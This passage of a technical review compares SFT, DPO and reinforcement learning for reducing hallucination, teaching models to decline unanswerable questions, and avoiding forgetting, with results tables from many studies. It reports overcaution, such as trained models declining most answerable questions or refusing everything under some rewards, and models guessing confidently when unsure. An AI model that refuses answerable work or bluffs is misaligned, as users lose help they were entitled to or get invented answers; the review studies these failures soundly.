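The matched experiments on images mostly compare one kind of preference training with another. Wang and colleagues changed the loss and kept the data the same, while Yu and colleagues changed the preferred answers and left the rejected ones unchanged. Only Li and colleagues compared SFT with preference training on the same corrections, but their preference runs also had extra loss terms and more training.

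A cleaner test would use Yu and colleagues' data to compare SFT on the preferred answers with DPO on the full pairs. Their best preferred answers are also good SFT targets, because the model generated them and they passed a check for hallucinations. mDPO's image-comparison term uses only the preferred answer, so adding it to an SFT run would show whether it works without preference pairs.

The effect of the supervised mixture still needs to be tested separately. None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments above varied the share of questions about absent objects or the amount of detail in captions while keeping the later training fixed. They also didn't include questions that the model should decline because the image doesn't contain enough information to answer them.

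For audio and video, the question is open. Wang and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to video, and Ko and colleagues suggest that theirs could extend to other kinds of input, but neither group tested this. The image results are only a rough guide, because a video model must also get the order of events right, and sound can mislead it about the picture. A useful first experiment would repeat Wang and colleagues' check by running DPO with the sound or the video removed. If the scores stayed the same, the model would be learning little about the sound or video from the preference pairs.

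## Which is better at teaching a model to decline what it cannot answer?

Online reinforcement learning has the best record of teaching a model to decline questions it can't answer while still answering the ones it can, if the reward also penalizes needless refusals. SFT on refusals reliably makes a model decline more often, but the model may then decline many questions it used to answer correctly. DPO has been the least predictable of the three. In one study of questions about images, it barely changed one model and raised another's refusal rate from 35% to 89%.

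### Guessing and over-refusal

A model may guess when it doesn't know an answer, or decline when it does, which is called over-refusal. Reducing one error often increases the other. In *Enhancing Legal LLMs through Metadata-Enriched RAG Pipelines and Direct Preference Optimization*, Maniyar, Singh and Reddy (2026) told a small Llama model to refuse legal questions if the supplied text was insufficient. It refused 87% of the time when the text came from the wrong document, but also 53% of the time when the text was right. Without the instruction, it answered almost every question that came with the right text, but no longer refused reliably when the text was wrong.

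Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), blame guessing partly on how developers score answers. Training and tests usually give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a guess can only help. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It will average 70 points if it guesses on those 40 questions and 60 if it admits it doesn't know.

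A penalty for wrong answers changes this. The rule for when another claim pays also works for whole answers, except that declining may now earn a reward, $r$. With 1 point for a right answer and a penalty of $c$ for a wrong one, a model with a probability $p$ of being right should answer when

$$p > \frac{c+r}{1+c}$$

If a correct answer earns 1 point and declining earns 0, a model that loses nothing for wrong answers gets a higher expected score by guessing whenever its confidence is above zero. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% confident.

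### Relabeling uncertain questions

R-Tuning, a supervised method from 2024, is a common baseline in later work. The developer asks the model each training question several times, replaces the answers with "I don't know" where the model is uncertain, and fine-tunes the model on the result.

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, compared it with DPO and several kinds of GRPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained on 19,200 examples from Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. For the DPO pairs, they ranked correct answers, refusals and errors by how consistently the model had answered before. The table gives the percentages of questions answered correctly, declined and answered wrongly. The training did not include ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test.

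| Training | Natural Questions: correct / declined / wrong | ARC-Challenge: correct / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3 | 81.7 / 0.3 / 18.0 |
| SFT on the true answers | 40.0 / 0.0 / 60.0 | 77.6 / 0.0 / 22.4 |
| R-Tuning (SFT) | 24.8 / 56.8 / 18.4 | 10.3 / 87.8 / 1.9 |
| DPO | 28.7 / 30.7 / 40.6 | 54.9 / 5.2 / 39.9 |
| GRPO, credit for correct answers only | 56.3 / 0.0 / 43.7 | 82.4 / 0.0 / 17.6 |
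| GRPO, fixed three-way reward | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5 | 71.9 / 18.1 / 10.0 |
| KARL (GRPO) | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7 | 80.0 / 9.1 / 10.9 |

On Natural Questions, R-Tuning was better than DPO for almost any user who minds errors. If a correct answer scores one point and a refusal scores zero, R-Tuning scores higher whenever the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.2 points.

Both methods did badly on the unfamiliar test. The R-Tuning model declined 88% of the science questions, although the original model had answered 82% of them correctly. The DPO model rarely declined but made more than twice as many errors as the original.

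### Do models learn their limits or a pattern of refusal?

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that models partly imitate the surface form of refusal. They gave three commercial models true-or-false logic problems, then repeated the test with "Unknown" as a third option. Accuracy fell by an average of 20 points, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time, although every problem had a definite answer. Adding a random word such as "Cerulean" instead of "Unknown" had nearly the same effect. One model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

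Ling and colleagues conclude that the models could have answered the problems they declined, because they got about 66% of them right once the extra "Unknown" option was removed. But a model that knows a third of the answers to a set of true-or-false questions and guesses the rest will also score about 66%, so many of the refusals may have reflected real doubt. The models also chose "Unknown" much more often on problems that had no definite answer, and the option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

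There is some evidence that SFT strengthens the habit. In a comparison of three Olmo 3 7B variants, adding the "Unknown" option raised that answer's internal probability most in the SFT model, less in the base model, and least in a model trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base. Ling and colleagues suggest that refusals of impossible questions and refusals of hard questions look the same in supervised data, so the model can't tell whether it should respond to impossibility or difficulty. In their tests of Gemma models, the gap between instruction-tuned and base versions had largely closed at the two biggest sizes, so the problem may be less serious in large models.

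### How a reward for declining can backfire

Reinforcement learning can reward each outcome differently, but the right values are hard to set. The fixed three-way reward in the table gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. In theory, this teaches the model to answer only when it is more than 50% confident, but Gao and colleagues found that training could lead the model to decline everything, which they call the "abstention trap".

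The trap comes from how GRPO compares replies within a group. Suppose the model writes eight replies to a hard question, six wrong and two refusals. The average reward is −0.75, so both refusals are above average and become more likely. Early in training, when a group contained both refusals and other replies, the other replies were most often all wrong. The model therefore became more likely to refuse before it had learned which questions it could answer. When every reply in a group is a refusal, the rewards are all equal and the model learns nothing from that group.

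KARL bases its reward on whether a group of replies includes a correct one. If it does, correct replies earn 1, while errors and refusals both earn −1. If it doesn't, refusals earn 1 and errors earn −1. In the first stage of training, half of the data uses a simpler reward that gives credit only for correct answers, so groups with no correct reply have no effect. The second stage applies the KARL reward to all the data.

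This reward sets a lower bar for answering than the fixed one. Suppose the other $n$ replies in the group all attempt an answer, each with a probability $p$ of being right. Declining earns 1 only if all of them are wrong, and answering earns 1 with probability $p$. Both earn −1 otherwise. Ignoring GRPO's rescaling of rewards within a group, answering pays when

$$p > (1-p)^n$$

With seven other replies, the threshold is about 20%, and it rises as more of them decline. This may partly explain why KARL kept more correct answers than the fixed reward but also made more errors. If refusals count as zero, the fixed reward gave the better model on Natural Questions for anyone who thinks a wrong answer is more than 1.5 times as bad as a right one is good.

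Gao and colleagues rank KARL first on a reliability score that hides this choice. If $T$, $U$ and $F$ are the shares of correct answers, refusals and errors, the score is

$$(1-U)(1-F) + UT = T + U(1-U)$$

The second form follows because the three shares add up to 1. Once a model declines half of the questions, further refusals lower the score even if they replace wrong answers. If a model answered only the 38.7% of questions that the original Llama got right and declined the rest, it would make no errors but would score 62.4, below KARL's 66.8.

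### Changing the reward for declining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for declining to answer but kept the rewards for correct and wrong answers fixed at 1 and −1. They trained two small models with GRPO and tested them on medical questions that offered four answers plus "I don't know". The second column is calculated from the threshold formula.

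| Reward for declining | Confidence at which answering pays | Granite 3.3 2B: correct / declined / wrong | Qwen3 4B: correct / declined / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 0.0 / 50.8 | 60.6 / 0.0 / 39.3 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 7.0 / 46.4 | 60.0 / 6.5 / 33.3 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0 / 78.0 / 6.0 | 55.7 / 16.0 / 27.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0.0 / 100.0 / 0.0 | 48.0 / 41.0 / 10.3 |

A blind guess among four answers is right 25% of the time, so a reward of −0.5 for declining gives a model no reason to do so, and neither model did. When the reward was 0.3, Granite declined every question. This earned it 0.30 points per question, only slightly less than the 0.32 it would have earned by behaving as it did in the row above.

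Before training, Qwen answered 65.4% of questions correctly and 27.3% wrongly when it had the option to decline. Training with the highest reward lowered both figures by about 17 points, so the model lost about one correct answer for every wrong one it avoided. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in these results are unreliable.

On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never declined before training, so GRPO had almost no refusals to reward. After training, it got 66% right and 34% wrong, and declined none. Jha and colleagues tried to fix this with a round of SFT, replacing 30% of the answers, chosen at random, with "I don't know". After GRPO with a different reward, that model declined some questions and got 35% right and 26% wrong. Per hundred questions, it gave 31 fewer right answers and 8 fewer wrong ones than the model trained with GRPO alone.

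### SFT and reinforcement learning on the same questions

An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, trained two models with SFT and with GRPO on the same data, labelled by how much a model's sampled answers to a question differed in meaning. They also tested R-Tuning and their own method, FISCORE, in which the model answers and then adds "sure" or "unsure". An "unsure" counts as declining. FISCORE rewards "sure" when at least half of ten sampled answers agree in meaning and "unsure" otherwise, and it separately rewards correct answers.

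The score, from 0 to 100, combines how well the model still answers questions it could answer before training and how well it declines the rest. The unseen column averages the scores on three datasets that training did not use.

| Training | Llama 3 8B, training dataset | Llama 3 8B, unseen | Qwen2.5 7B, training dataset | Qwen2.5 7B, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning (SFT) | 79.0 | 44.2 | 82.7 | 47.1 |
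| SFT on the shared labels | 76.6 | 39.6 | 76.5 | 48.9 |
| GRPO on the shared labels | 73.9 | 57.2 | 79.0 | 62.8 |
| FISCORE (GRPO) | 74.3 | 64.8 | 76.6 | 70.8 |

With the shared labels, neither method was consistently better on the dataset used for training, but GRPO did better on all three unseen datasets with both models. This is good evidence that refusals learned by online reinforcement learning carry over better to new questions. On one unseen set of science questions, R-Tuning cut Llama's accuracy from 65.3% to 14.6%, while FISCORE's model scored 52.4%.

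In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) studied questions that lack a necessary fact, such as a mathematics problem with an undefined variable. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to decline these questions and name what was missing. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3, wrote the supervised answers. In one run, the supervised fine-tuning set also covered the questions used for reinforcement learning, and training lasted for the same number of steps.

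| Training | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions declined | Answerable questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 18.8% | 48.8% |
| SFT | 51.9% | 17.3% | 55.4% |
| SFT, also on the reinforcement learning questions | 78.4% | 24.1% | 47.1% |
| GRPO without SFT | 65.1% | 12.5% | 53.3% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 68.1% | 20.4% | 57.2% |
| SFT, then GRPO with no penalty for needless refusals | 82.4% | 36.2% | 46.1% |

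The larger SFT run declined more of the unanswerable questions than SFT followed by GRPO, but its accuracy on the answerable ones was 10 points lower. GRPO without the penalty for needless refusals had a similar problem. Much of GRPO's advantage over SFT here therefore seems to come from that explicit penalty, which the SFT loss lacks.

SFT still improved the content of the refusals. GRPO without it declined 65% of the unanswerable questions but correctly named the missing information in only 8.5% of them, compared with 55.1% after both stages. Liang and colleagues also trained a version without unanswerable questions. It answered 67.5% of the answerable questions correctly, the best result of any run, but declined only 4.4% of the unanswerable ones.

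### What happens in a full training pipeline?

Most developers do not train mainly for refusal, so the effect of ordinary post-training on refusal also matters. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) contains over 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and others leave out necessary details, such as a question about a drug dose for a dog that doesn't give the dog's weight.

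Kirichenko and colleagues followed Tülu 3, an open series of models built on Llama 3.1, through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. For most types of unanswerable question, the share that the models declined rose through SFT and DPO, then fell after reinforcement learning. For questions with missing details, however, the share dropped sharply during SFT. They suggest that the training data contained too few questions of this kind.

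The final drop fits the results from smaller experiments. Gao and colleagues' models stopped declining altogether when GRPO rewarded only correct answers. The reward is a likelier cause than reinforcement learning itself, since the same algorithm made Granite decline everything when refusals earned a high reward.

SFT can do similar damage. Kirichenko and colleagues tested s1.1 and a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Both models had learned to reason at length by imitating written solutions, without a reinforcement learning stage of their own. On average, they declined 24% less often than the models they started from. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite final answer.

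### Images that lack the evidence

Suresh, Dayal and colleagues compared SFT with three preference methods on questions that an image can't answer (*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, October 2026). They trained three vision-language models and tested each on 900 questions about 176 images. The refusal rates below are for prompts that did not mention refusing. The last column gives the highest share, across the three models, of replies that combined a refusal with an attempted answer. It also covers prompts that told the model to refuse if the evidence was insufficient.

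| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Highest share of mixed replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 26.6% | 34.7% | 5.3% |
| SFT | 87.7% | 90.3% | 94.9% | 30.8% |
| ORPO | 83.9% | 87.3% | 94.2% | 33.2% |
| DPO | 40.4% | 31.1% | 88.7% | 24.1% |
| SimPO | 20.0% | 27.7% | 38.9% | 7.9% |

SFT and ORPO, whose loss includes an SFT term, raised refusal rates to between 83.9% and 94.9%. Rates with DPO ranged from 31.1% to 88.7%, and SimPO had little effect. The loss functions may explain the difference, because SFT trains the refusal directly, whereas a model can satisfy DPO or SimPO by replacing the rejected answer with a different unsupported one. Suresh and colleagues did not test this explanation, and DPO's success with Qwen shows that this failure is not inevitable.

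High refusal rates overstate what SFT and ORPO achieved, because up to a third of replies contained both a refusal and an attempt to answer, which could still give the user an invented detail. The prompt also had a large effect. InternVL3-8B, with no further training, went from a 26.6% refusal rate to 65.4% when told to refuse if the image lacked evidence, a far larger increase than DPO produced without that instruction.

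The study found no sign of blanket refusal. No trained model refused a simple request to explain what was in an image, and accuracy on MMMU, a broad test of questions with images, did not change detectably. But the study did not measure how often the models declined specific questions that only looked unanswerable.

### How often do current models guess?

The firm Artificial Analysis measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the factual questions it fails to answer correctly. In late October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort, and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. In November, it was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort.

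A model that knows a lot can still have a high rate. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the test's questions correctly than GPT-6.2 Astra. A low rate doesn't guarantee good judgment. The R-Tuning model that declined 88% of the science questions guessed 2% of the time by the same measure, but it answered just 10% of the questions correctly.

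Without knowing how developers trained the leading models, we can't tell whether SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning caused these differences between them. Jha and colleagues moved Granite from declining nothing to declining everything by changing one number in the reward, so two developers could use the same method and end up at opposite ends of this range.

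## When does training for one goal damage another?

Training that improves one ability can weaken another, an effect known as negative transfer. A model that learns open-ended conversation may stray from the articles it summarizes, and one that learns to write accurate biographies may do worse on short factual questions. SFT, DPO and online reinforcement learning have all caused such losses. The damage seems to depend less on the method than on how narrow the training data are and how far training moves the model from its starting point.

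### Following instructions and keeping to a text

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Dancing in Chains* that training a model to follow instructions could make it less faithful to a supplied text, and vice versa. They first trained LLaMA-7B to answer questions from passages and to summarize articles, then fine-tuned it on about 257,000 general instructions. GPT-4's rating of how well the model followed instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.74. But the model's faithfulness on summaries and full-sentence answers, measured by whether the source implied what the model wrote, fell from 0.82 to 0.55.

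They also tested the opposite order with Vicuna-7B, a version of LLaMA that had already learned from chat conversations:

| Further training of Vicuna-7B | Faithfulness, summaries and full-sentence answers | Faithfulness, short extracts | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Tasks with a source text | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.49 |
| Those tasks mixed with general instructions | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.75 |
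| Mixed, then 8,000 of the model's own best answers | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| Mixed, then 2,000 answers picked from more samples | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

Answer length explains part of the conflict. Answers in the general instruction data averaged 305 tokens, while those in the source-based training sets averaged between 6 and 76. After source-based training, instruction-following scores fell by 37% overall, but by only 22% where answer length had hardly changed.

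The test prompts told the model not to add information beyond the passages, so a model that had become better at following instructions should have become more faithful. A likely reason it didn't is that Wu and colleagues had removed every example with a source text from the general instructions. The second round of training therefore gave the model no practice in using source texts.

Mixing the two kinds of data removed most of the conflict between the two goals. Compared with source-based training alone, it lowered faithfulness on summaries by 0.02 points and restored most of the lost ability to follow instructions.

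The last two rows come from the RESET method. The mixed model writes several answers to each prompt, automatic judges rate them, and SFT continues on the best ones. This is still supervised training, but on the model's own top-rated answers. The gains also appeared on datasets outside the training set, though the same faithfulness measure helped to choose the answers and score the results.

### Why did reasoning models invent more?

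Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and many learned to do so through reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Chen and colleagues compared two of them with their conventional counterparts on the same six tests of long answers that they used for their own factuality training:

| Model | Precision | Supported claims per answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 |
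| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 44.7% | 27.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 51.4% | 21.9 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 38.3% | 27.3 |

Both reasoning models had lower precision on all six tests. QwQ gave more supported claims than Qwen, but R1 gave fewer than V3. GPT-4o still preferred R1's answers to V3's 55% of the time and QwQ's to Qwen's 68% of the time, so a developer who looked only at win rates would have missed the problem. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

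Chen and colleagues suspect that the reinforcement learning concentrated on mathematics and code and neglected facts. In *The Hallucination Dilemma*, Li and Ng (2025) examined 200 questions that V3 answered correctly and R1 did not, and traced most of R1's errors to false steps in its reasoning. Rewarding only the final answer does not discourage such steps, and can reinforce them when the answer happens to be right.

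They also give three theoretical reasons why this kind of reward could increase confabulation:

- **Noisy updates.** If a model answers correctly with probability $p$ and earns a reward only then, the noise in each update relative to its average size is about $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. The ratio is 1 when $p$ is 50% and about 10 when $p$ is 1%.
- **Exploration.** To find rare correct answers, the model has to keep trying unlikely ones, many of which are false.
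- **Dead ends.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer never earns a reward, so nothing pushes it to change.

These reasons better explain why training fails to correct errors than why a model would lose accuracy it already had. They also can't be the whole explanation, because SFT on written reasoning was associated with similar losses. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained to imitate R1's reasoning, answered 8.8% of TruthfulQA's questions truthfully, compared with 26.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When choosing between two answers, the distilled model scored 14.6%, far below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of its failures may come from not answering in the required format.

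Li and Ng's remedy, FSPO, checks each sentence of the reasoning against supplied evidence. A sentence scores 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the reward for the final answer. GRPO normally raises or lowers the probability of a whole response, but FSPO also lowers the probability of false sentences in good responses and raises the probability of true sentences in bad ones.

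Training Qwen2.5-7B with FSPO on 8,000 mathematics problems and 2,000 multi-step factual questions raised its TruthfulQA score from 38.2% to 58.4% and its accuracy on the MATH-500 mathematics benchmark from 35.7% to 75.5%. FSPO also beat ordinary GRPO on the same data, both on mathematics and on telling correct answers from false ones. But using 8,000 factual questions instead of 2,000 lowered mathematics accuracy, so the balance of tasks still mattered.

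Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to make a reasoning model less factual. Chen and colleagues' own Llama model also improved when they trained it with a reward for factuality.

### What does factuality training damage?

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, tested whether factuality training on biographies would carry over to other questions. They had two Llama models write biographies, ranked the biographies by FActScore, and trained each model on about 2,700 pairs with five preference losses, including DPO. They then tried adding two other kinds of pairs. The table shows the results for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct with DPO. The first two columns are FActScores and the last two are accuracy.

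| Training pairs | Biographies | Open-ended requests | Questions with a false premise | Short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 |
| Biographies | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 |
| Biographies and single facts | 90.7 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 77.3 |
| Biographies and trivia questions | 91.8 | 71.7 | 50.2 | 77.9 |

Training on biographies lowered both models' accuracy on short questions with all five loss functions. On questions with a false premise, four of the five made LLaMA-3 worse, by as much as 36 points. The paper's headline figure, a maximum drop of 8.47%, doesn't show this because it is an average over all four tests. LLaMA-2 improved on false-premise questions with all five loss functions, but it had started at only 23%.

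Yuan and colleagues blame "under-alignment", meaning the training changed the model too little outside biographies. They compared the words the trained LLaMA-2 chose with the original model's preferences, and found less than a third as many changes on open-ended requests as on biographies. This could explain why open-ended answers improved so little, but not why LLaMA-3 lost 27 points on false premises, since a model that hardly changed would have kept its old score. The biography prompts may have taught LLaMA-3 to accept whatever a question assumes, because each one named a real, well-known person.

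Their remedy is to split the biographies into single facts and repeatedly ask the model whether each is true. When the model judges a fact correctly only some of the time, they use a correct verdict as the preferred answer and a wrong one as the rejected answer. Adding about 2,000 such pairs restored accuracy on short questions and recovered some of the loss on false premises, but erased most of the gain on open-ended requests. Pairs made from trivia questions also restored accuracy on short questions but did not help with false premises. The added pairs mainly helped with the kinds of questions they resembled.

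#### General ability in image models

Preference training against invented objects can also weaken a model's other visual skills. In *DA-DPO*, Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B after DPO on several datasets. GQA tests reasoning about images, and SEED-Bench is a broad multiple-choice test.

| Training | Object HalBench hallucination rate | GQA accuracy | SEED-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
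| None | 54.7% | 62.0% | 66.1% |
| DPO, 180,000 automatically made pairs | 43.3% | 45.3% | 57.8% |
| DA-DPO, the same source of pairs | 39.7% | 59.8% | 64.8% |
| DPO, 10,000 pairs rated by GPT-4V | 49.0% | 59.8% | 63.5% |
| DPO, 10,000 pairs rated by people | 58.3% | 60.7% | 64.5% |

DPO lowered the GQA score by nearly 17 points with the largest dataset, but by only 1 to 2 points with the smaller ones. All three runs used the same loss function, so the amount or kind of data must have mattered. However, the second row comes from a model that an earlier group released, and differences in its training may account for some of the gap.

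Qiu and colleagues argue that DPO overfits to easy pairs, in which the rejected answer is obviously wrong. Their method, DA-DPO, estimates how easy each pair is from two existing models. CLIP, which measures how well a text matches an image, compares the two answers, and LLaVA compares the probabilities it gives them. The combined score sets a multiplier $m$ between 1 and 2, which is highest for the easiest pairs. If $g$ is the gap inside DPO's logistic function, the loss for a pair becomes

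$$-\log \sigma(m\,g), \qquad \text{with an update in proportion to } m\,\sigma(-m\,g)$$

When training starts, $g$ is 0 and an easy pair with $m = 2$ has twice the influence of a hard pair with $m = 1$. Once $g$ reaches 3, the easy pair has about a tenth of the hard pair's influence. The model therefore learns easy pairs quickly and then learns little more from them.

Dropping the easiest 10% to 50% of the pairs worked less well. It raised GQA accuracy above that of ordinary DPO but lowered SEED-Bench accuracy, and both ended between 50% and 57%. The evidence that easy pairs cause the damage is mixed. When CLIP ranked the pairs, DPO on the hardest quarter gave a hallucination rate of 41.3%, compared with 52.7% for the easiest quarter, but there was no clear trend when LLaVA ranked them.

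#### Sound against video

In models that take both sound and video, training on one can make the model worse at using the other. *OMNIDPO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the image comparison used in mDPO to these inputs. One loss term compares clear video with noisy video, and another does the same for sound.

Qwen2.5-Omni was trained with each term separately, then with both terms and ordinary DPO. The table shows how often it correctly answered "no" when asked about an absent object or sound.

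| Training | Video questions | Sound questions | Questions combining both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 78.0% | 90.5% |
| Sound term only | 82.5% | 82.5% | 93.5% |
| Video term only | 88.5% | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| Both terms and DPO | 89.5% | 83.5% | 94.5% |

The video term raised scores on video questions by 2 points and lowered scores on sound questions by 15. The model still recognized about 90% of the sounds that were present, so it was mainly answering "yes" too often. Perhaps it had learned to rely on the picture, and reported barking whenever a dog was visible. The 4-point loss from the sound term is small enough that chance could explain it.

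Combining the terms prevented both losses. But the combined run also included ordinary DPO on pairs of answers, and no run used the two terms without it, so some of the recovery may have come from those pairs. The experiment did not include SFT, so it can't show whether supervised data would have caused the same interference.

### Does reinforcement learning forget less than SFT?

In the controlled comparisons so far, online reinforcement learning usually preserves more of a model's earlier abilities than SFT. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT with GRPO by training Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools. The GRPO runs rewarded only success and had no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

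The comparison covered dozens of settings and used the best tradeoff each method could reach. Scores on older tests such as MMLU and TruthfulQA barely changed as the model learned the new task with GRPO, but they fell with SFT, most sharply after training on mathematics.

The best predictor of the loss was how far the model's answers had moved on the new task:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

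Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $\pi$ is the trained one, and the average is over prompts from the new task. A simple curve in $D$ explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a smaller experiment with image classifiers, while the size of the parameter changes explained at most 58% there. These results fit the success of self-distillation, which protects stored facts by limiting changes in a model's outputs.

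The smaller experiment shows why reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the starting model. A network sees a handwritten digit, and if the digit is even, any even digit counts as a correct answer. Suppose the network initially gives 60% probability to 4, 10% to 8, 5% to 0 and 25% to odd digits. Reinforcement learning can remove the odd digits and scale up the others in proportion, which raises 4 to 80%. SFT may instead train the network on the label 0 every time.

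Both solutions are fully correct, but the second is much farther from the starting point. The KL divergence in the reverse direction, which predicted forgetting almost as well, is 0.29 for the first solution and 3.0 for the second.

SFT can also keep a network close to its starting point if the labels are suitable. When Shenfeld and colleagues used the correct labels nearest to the network's starting probabilities, SFT caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on data from a model already trained with reinforcement learning caused no more forgetting than that model had shown.

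#### SFT on the model's own answers

The same explanation predicts that SFT should forget little when it uses the model's own answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| Method | Training answers | Uses wrong answers? | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model's own, sampled as it learns | Yes | Low |
| SFT on correct answers only | The model's own, sampled as it learns | No | Low |
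| Ordinary SFT | Fixed, from elsewhere | No | High |
| SimPO | Fixed, from elsewhere | Yes | High |

Training on fresh answers from the model reduced forgetting, while training against wrong answers made little difference. Preference training on fixed pairs therefore doesn't necessarily share this advantage of online reinforcement learning. DPO might still cause less forgetting than SimPO did here, because it uses a reference model and often trains on pairs written by the model being trained.

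*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that SFT on a model's own answers still caused severe forgetting when all the answers were sampled from the initial model. Sampling new answers at the start of each pass through the data reduced the forgetting.

Repetition is a likely reason. If the model originally gave one answer 5% of the time, SFT on that answer alone keeps pushing its probability toward 100%. This makes the model's outputs very different from its original ones, even though the model wrote that answer itself. Training on fresh samples would keep some of the original variety.

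In an experiment by Chen, Asai and colleagues, Qwen3-8B lost little general ability when it was trained on a fixed set of its own answers. But this supervised fine-tuning (SFT) also improved its accuracy very little, so the training may not have changed the model much.

### Method, narrow data or distance?

The training method alone does not explain the damage well. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used SFT to train two smaller models on answers by Qwen3-32B. Gemma-3-12B forgot much more broadly than Qwen3-14B, whose style was closer to the model it imitated. The Qwen model trained with SFT also beat the reinforcement learning models on GPQA-Diamond, a hard science test outside the training data.

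The case against narrow data is stronger. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that, in a simple model with one old and one new behavior, SFT on new examples alone drives the share of the old behavior to zero. Adding old examples prevents this. Real models don't forget so completely, but *Dancing in Chains* also found a benefit from mixing data.

But narrow training doesn't always do harm. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, GRPO on mathematics alone caused little forgetting. The losses in R1 and QwQ seem to conflict with this result, but those models were trained far more extensively, so they may have moved much further from their starting models. The tests also differed, and counting the false claims in a long answer can reveal damage that a multiple-choice exam misses.

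Most of the evidence suggests that a model forgets more the further training moves it from its starting point. In *GFT* (2026), SFT moved a small mathematics model furthest and caused the most forgetting, while GRPO kept it close to its starting point and preserved most of its abilities. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), however, the model trained with reinforcement learning kept more of its earlier ability than the SFT model, even though its outputs had moved further. SFT had changed the model's internal circuits more, so measuring only the change in outputs can miss part of the damage.

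The distance a model moves also can't predict which ability will suffer. The video term in OmniDPO improved one kind of answer and badly damaged another in the same model. Most plausibly, the data largely determine which abilities are at risk, and the distance affects how much the model loses. The method matters partly because it influences that distance.

This remains a hypothesis for factuality training, because Shenfeld and colleagues trained on other tasks and did not count false claims in long answers. A direct test would train separate copies of one model on biographies with SFT, DPO and GRPO, stop each run at the same distance from the starting model, and compare how much performance each lost on short questions and questions with false premises. Repeating the runs with those question types in the training mix would show how much of that loss broader data can prevent.
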